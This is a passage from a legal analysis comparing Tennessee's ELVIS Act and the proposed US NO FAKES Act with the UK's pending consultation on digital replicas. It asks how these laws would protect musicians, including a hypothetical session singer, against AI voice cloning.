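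Exceptions like those in copyright law, the usual answer to concerns about restricting expression, would only partly solve the problem. An exception is a defence, and a film-maker has to pay a lawyer to find out whether it applies. Streaming services also have little reason to defend a parody when they receive a takedown complaint. A narrow definition of a replica and a quick way for uploaders to contest removals would help.

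These companies also have commercial interests at stake, because studios would have to pay for some of the permissions and AI companies could face claims. The objection is still a good one against a right over every evocation of a person, but it is much weaker against a rule that stops a company from selling new songs in Ruth's voice without asking her.

### Where government policy stands

The government asked about digital replicas in its consultation on copyright and AI, which ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and drew 11,520 responses. In a December 2025 answer, Baroness Twycross told the House of Lords that intervention required "careful consideration given the complex legal landscape" (Parallel Parliament, *Arts*, 2025).

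On 6 March 2026, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report, which called for new law on replicas. On 18 March, the UK Government said it would explore options that included a new digital replica or personality right. It found some support across sectors for stronger protection, but no agreement on what form that protection should take or whom it should cover.

On 15 May the government promised a separate consultation on replicas that summer, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. On 1 September, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas* that the government had again said it would consult, days after actors called for protection against voice cloning. The consultation still hadn't begun by 13 October. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the minister to ask for a launch date (House of Commons,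 *AI and copyright*, 2026).

The law firm Mills & Reeve called for standalone legislation in its My Name, My Face campaign, which Business Quarter's *Deepfake campaign demands stronger identity rights* (2026) covered on 24 November. Equity's open letter followed on 30 November. More than 6,000 people had signed it by then, according to Bryant's *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (2026). Within a week, Bosher had started her own petition for a new publicity right, according to Noizii's *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (2026).

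When Equity published its letter, the culture department said the consultation would open before the end of the year. It had not opened by 30 November. When it opens, Pohl and the Musicians' Union will have to say whether they want a personality right, the Council's narrower replica right or stronger performers' rights, and whether musicians should be able to sign that protection away.

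## How the ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act compare

American lawmakers have already drafted answers to many of the questions facing Parliament. They could build on the existing right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity. This right exists only in state law. Fohrman and Mestel (2026), in *The Next Music Asset*, note that the states differ on what it covers, how long it lasts and whether people can transfer it.

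In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, and she declined. The agency had permission to use the song, so it hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound like Midler's record. In *Midler v Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court applying California law held that it was unlawful to deliberately imitate a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

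Midler didn't have to prove that viewers thought she had endorsed the car, so her claim was easier to make than Rihanna's against Topshop. But the ruling protects only well-known voices, so it wouldn't help Ruth, the session singer whose voice a stranger cloned for a new song.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee had protected names, photographs and likenesses since 1984, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), or ELVIS Act, extended this protection to voices from 1 July 2024. The act gives every individual a property right in their voice. It defines "voice" as a sound that people can readily identify and attribute to a particular individual, whether it is the real voice or a simulation.

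The old law covered advertising, merchandise and fundraising. Under the new one, anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person hasn't authorised it, is liable even if they aren't selling anything. Suppliers of tools are also liable if a tool's primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. That probably includes an app that offers a Drake voice, but not a general music model like Suno's, which isn't designed to produce anyone in particular.

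A record company can sue too if it has the singer under an exclusive recording contract or holds an exclusive licence to distribute their recordings. Claimants can seek money and injunctions, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and a violation is also a crime with a maximum sentence of just under a year in jail.

The exceptions cover news, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, fleeting uses and most portrayals of real people in films, but only to the extent that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects the use. A comedian therefore can't tell from the list of exceptions alone whether a parody is legal.

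Two features of Tennessee's law would worry Musicians' Union members if Parliament copied them. An older section of the state code, which the Act left unchanged, makes the right freely assignable, so a label could take it from Ruth in a session contract. The definition of voice also isn't limited to computer-generated imitations. Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds* warns that cover bands and other human imitators may be liable. In November 2025 Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola under the Act over an advert, alleging that the company had used a Cash tribute singer to imitate his voice. That dispute is much closer to Midler's than to a voice-cloning case.

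The right lasts for ten years after a person's death, and then continues until their heirs go two years without using it commercially. Keeping a record on sale counts as use, so Elvis Presley's heirs could hold the right for as long as anyone sells his music.

### What the NO FAKES Act would do

The NO FAKES Act would create a nationwide digital replica right. The latest text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), dates from 24 June and covers only computer-generated imitations that are highly realistic and readily identifiable as a particular person, so it would not cover a human tribute singer's performance.

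Nobody could assign the right during their lifetime, even in bankruptcy. A living person could license it for up to ten years at a time, in a written agreement that they sign themselves and that includes a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. For under-18s, the limit would be five years, and a court would have to approve the licence. These limits wouldn't apply to licences under a collective agreement that deals with replicas.

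This is much better for working musicians than Tennessee's law, but it has gaps that labels could use. A licence can be exclusive, so a label could demand a ten-year exclusive licence from every singer it books and ask for another when the first expires. It could also keep selling the recordings it made under the expired licence. If a contract covers the use of a replica, the bill creates liability only if the parties signed that contract after the bill became law. Labels could then argue that an old transfer of "all rights" included cloning. Pohl has criticised this kind of reliance on old contracts.

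The right would last for ten years after death. Heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, while the voice or likeness was still in authorised public use. As in Tennessee, keeping a record on sale would be enough to extend the right.

Websites that mainly carry users' uploads would have to remove a replica as soon as feasible after receiving a valid notice, and then remove later uploads of the same file. Music streaming services would have these duties only if they carry a significant amount of user-uploaded music. Spotify gets its tracks from labels and distributors, so these duties may not apply to it. It would still be liable if it knew that a track was an unauthorised replica and left it up, and the distributor could be liable too.

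Like Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the NO FAKES Act would make suppliers liable for AI tools designed or marketed to clone particular people without permission, but mostly not for general AI tools.

An individual who released an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 per work, and a company at least $25,000. An online service that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. Claimants could instead recover their actual losses plus the defendant's profits if the total was higher. Labelling the replica as AI-generated or unauthorised would not be a defence, whereas in the UK a clear enough label might defeat a passing off claim.

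The bill also protects a defendant from liability if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the person resembled either isn't publicly recognised or has a voice or likeness with no commercial value. Jorja Smith is well known and her voice has commercial value, so the producer of "I Run" couldn't rely on coincidence, though Smith would still have to prove that he knew the vocal was an unauthorised replica of her or deliberately avoided finding out. The rule is harsher on someone who naturally sounds like a star and licenses a model of her own voice. Coincidence wouldn't protect her either, and she would have to argue that the replica is of herself.

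The NO FAKES Act excludes news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, among other uses. Most of these exclusions, unlike those in Tennessee's ELVIS Act, don't depend on the First Amendment. The bill would override future state laws on digital replicas in expressive works such as songs and films, but it would preserve replica laws that existed on 2 January 2025, including the ELVIS Act.

### Where the bill stands, and who opposes it

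The NO FAKES Act is not law. Its sponsors introduced the current version on 20 May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. It is the fourth version in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026).

On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the NO FAKES Act's sponsors, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it, although he had voted for it in committee, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Chris Coons, another sponsor, called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

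Record companies and musicians' unions both support the NO FAKES Act. The RIAA, the American record labels' trade body, backs it in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). A press release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, lists the American Federation of Musicians, the closest US counterpart to Pohl's union, among the supporters. The bill probably suits both labels and unions because musicians keep ownership, while labels can buy licences and sue over clones of their exclusive artists. YouTube, which would have to handle the takedown notices, also supports the bill.

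Most opponents object on free speech grounds. Complete Music Update (2026) quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying the bill would make it easier to "suppress commentary, satire and other lawful speech". In committee, Cruz gave the example of AI-generated campaign videos that showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman and Luke Skywalker, according to CMS's *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026). The example is odd because Pratt doesn't need anyone's permission to use a replica of himself. A video that mocked a rival with a replica of the rival would be a better example, because its maker would have to rely on the exclusion for satire.

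The objection to the takedown system is harder to answer. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade group, says the system gives platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful material, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. A platform may owe damages for wrongly leaving a replica up but loses very little by wrongly removing a parody.

The sponsors have tried to address this point. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000, and a platform that reasonably believed the material wasn't a replica would owe only actual damages. The 2026 version also lets uploaders contest a removal, but they must sign the form by hand in front of a notary. The platform must wait at least 14 days before restoring the material, and isn't required to restore it at all. Jokes about current news would be out of date by then, which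 is a good reason to redesign the procedure.

### Ruth in Nashville

If Ruth and the stranger both lived in Nashville, she would have a decent claim under the ELVIS Act. She wouldn't need to be famous, own the old recording or show that listeners were confused. The stranger trained a model on her vocal without asking, so he could hardly deny knowing that she hadn't authorised the song.

Her main difficulty would be the requirement that the voice be "readily" identifiable, because neither the Act nor the bill specifies who has to recognise it. She should succeed if recognition by the producers who hire her is enough, but if ordinary listeners have to recognise her, the lack of a fame requirement loses much of its advantage.

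The NO FAKES Act would add at least $5,000 without requiring her to prove a loss, which matters because lost work is hard to prove. If she won, the court would also make the stranger pay reasonable legal fees. If she didn't know who he was, she could ask a court clerk, without first suing anyone, to order an online service to identify him. That would probably be cheaper than a Norwich Pharmacal application in England, but she might not be able to get an order against Spotify, which may fall outside the bill's definition of an online service.

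A guitarist would still have very little protection under either act if someone cloned their playing style. The ELVIS Act's definition of voice begins with "a sound", so a lawyer might try to apply it to a guitar, but it goes on to refer to the individual's actual voice or a simulation of it. The NO FAKES Act covers only voices and visual likenesses.

### When the clone is British

Suppose that Ruth and the stranger are in England, as in the original example. If only people in Britain can stream the song, neither measure is likely to help her. But distributors usually release music worldwide, and the NO FAKES Act has no nationality test. It applies to conduct that affects commerce within the US or between the US and other countries. CMS thinks that British businesses could be liable if their output reaches American audiences, and the same reasoning should apply to the stranger.

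Ruth could therefore send a notice to an American platform. The platform might remove the song everywhere for convenience, or it might block the song only in the US. She would struggle to make it block the song in Britain too, because American courts generally presume that Acts of Congress apply only within the US.

Suing the stranger in America would be worse, because English courts generally won't enforce an American judgment against someone who was outside the US and took no part in the case. The bill requires uploaders who contest a takedown to accept the authority of an American court, but the committee seems to have weakened this requirement for uploaders abroad. The earlier text required them to accept the courts of any district where the platform could be found. The latest text changes this to any district where the uploader can be found, and there may be no such district for a man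 in Leeds.

A British singer's claim under the ELVIS Act would be unlikely to succeed. The Act gives its right to "every individual", but a Tennessee court would need some connection between the stranger and the state. The UK's lack of an equivalent right can also count against British claimants. In 2002 an American appeals court rejected a claim by Princess Diana's estate over unlicensed memorabilia, because California's rules required it to apply the law of the place where she had lived, and British law gave her estate no right of publicity. A living singer suing in Tennessee might do better, but couldn't be sure of it.

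The NO FAKES Act would therefore give some help to British stars with American audiences and labels, but most of the union's members would get little from it beyond an occasional takedown.

### What Parliament could borrow

Pohl, the Musicians' Union and the Council of Music Makers do not appear to have taken a public position on either measure. The comparison comes from others, such as UK Music in its 2024 briefing and the UK Government, which flagged the NO FAKES Act in its March 2026 report. UK Music's members include both the union and the record labels' trade body, so its views aren't necessarily the union's.

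Parliament could copy the ban on lifetime assignment and most of the licence rules almost unchanged, preferably with a clause to stop record labels from relying on old contracts. It could also adopt the rule that labelling a recording as AI-generated is no defence. It could adopt the takedown duties too, if they clearly covered services like Spotify and let uploaders object more easily.

Fixed damages would be less familiar to English courts, which normally award what the claimant lost or a reasonable licence fee. Because a session singer's fee is small, Ruth might otherwise spend far more on a claim than she could win, which is a reason to adopt a fixed sum. The exemption for collective agreements needs more caution, because in Britain these agreements usually aren't legally enforceable between the union and the employer.

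Other parts of the American measures address problems specific to American law. The UK doesn't need the NO FAKES Act's rules on state law. It also doesn't need the clause that stops websites from relying on section 230, a federal law that shields them from most liability for what users post. British law already removes a host's protection if the host knows about unlawful material and doesn't act.

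Tennessee's exceptions wouldn't work in Britain as written, because they depend on First Amendment case law. British judges would have to weigh free expression against privacy under the Human Rights Act, so Parliament would need to specify what parodists and film-makers may do.
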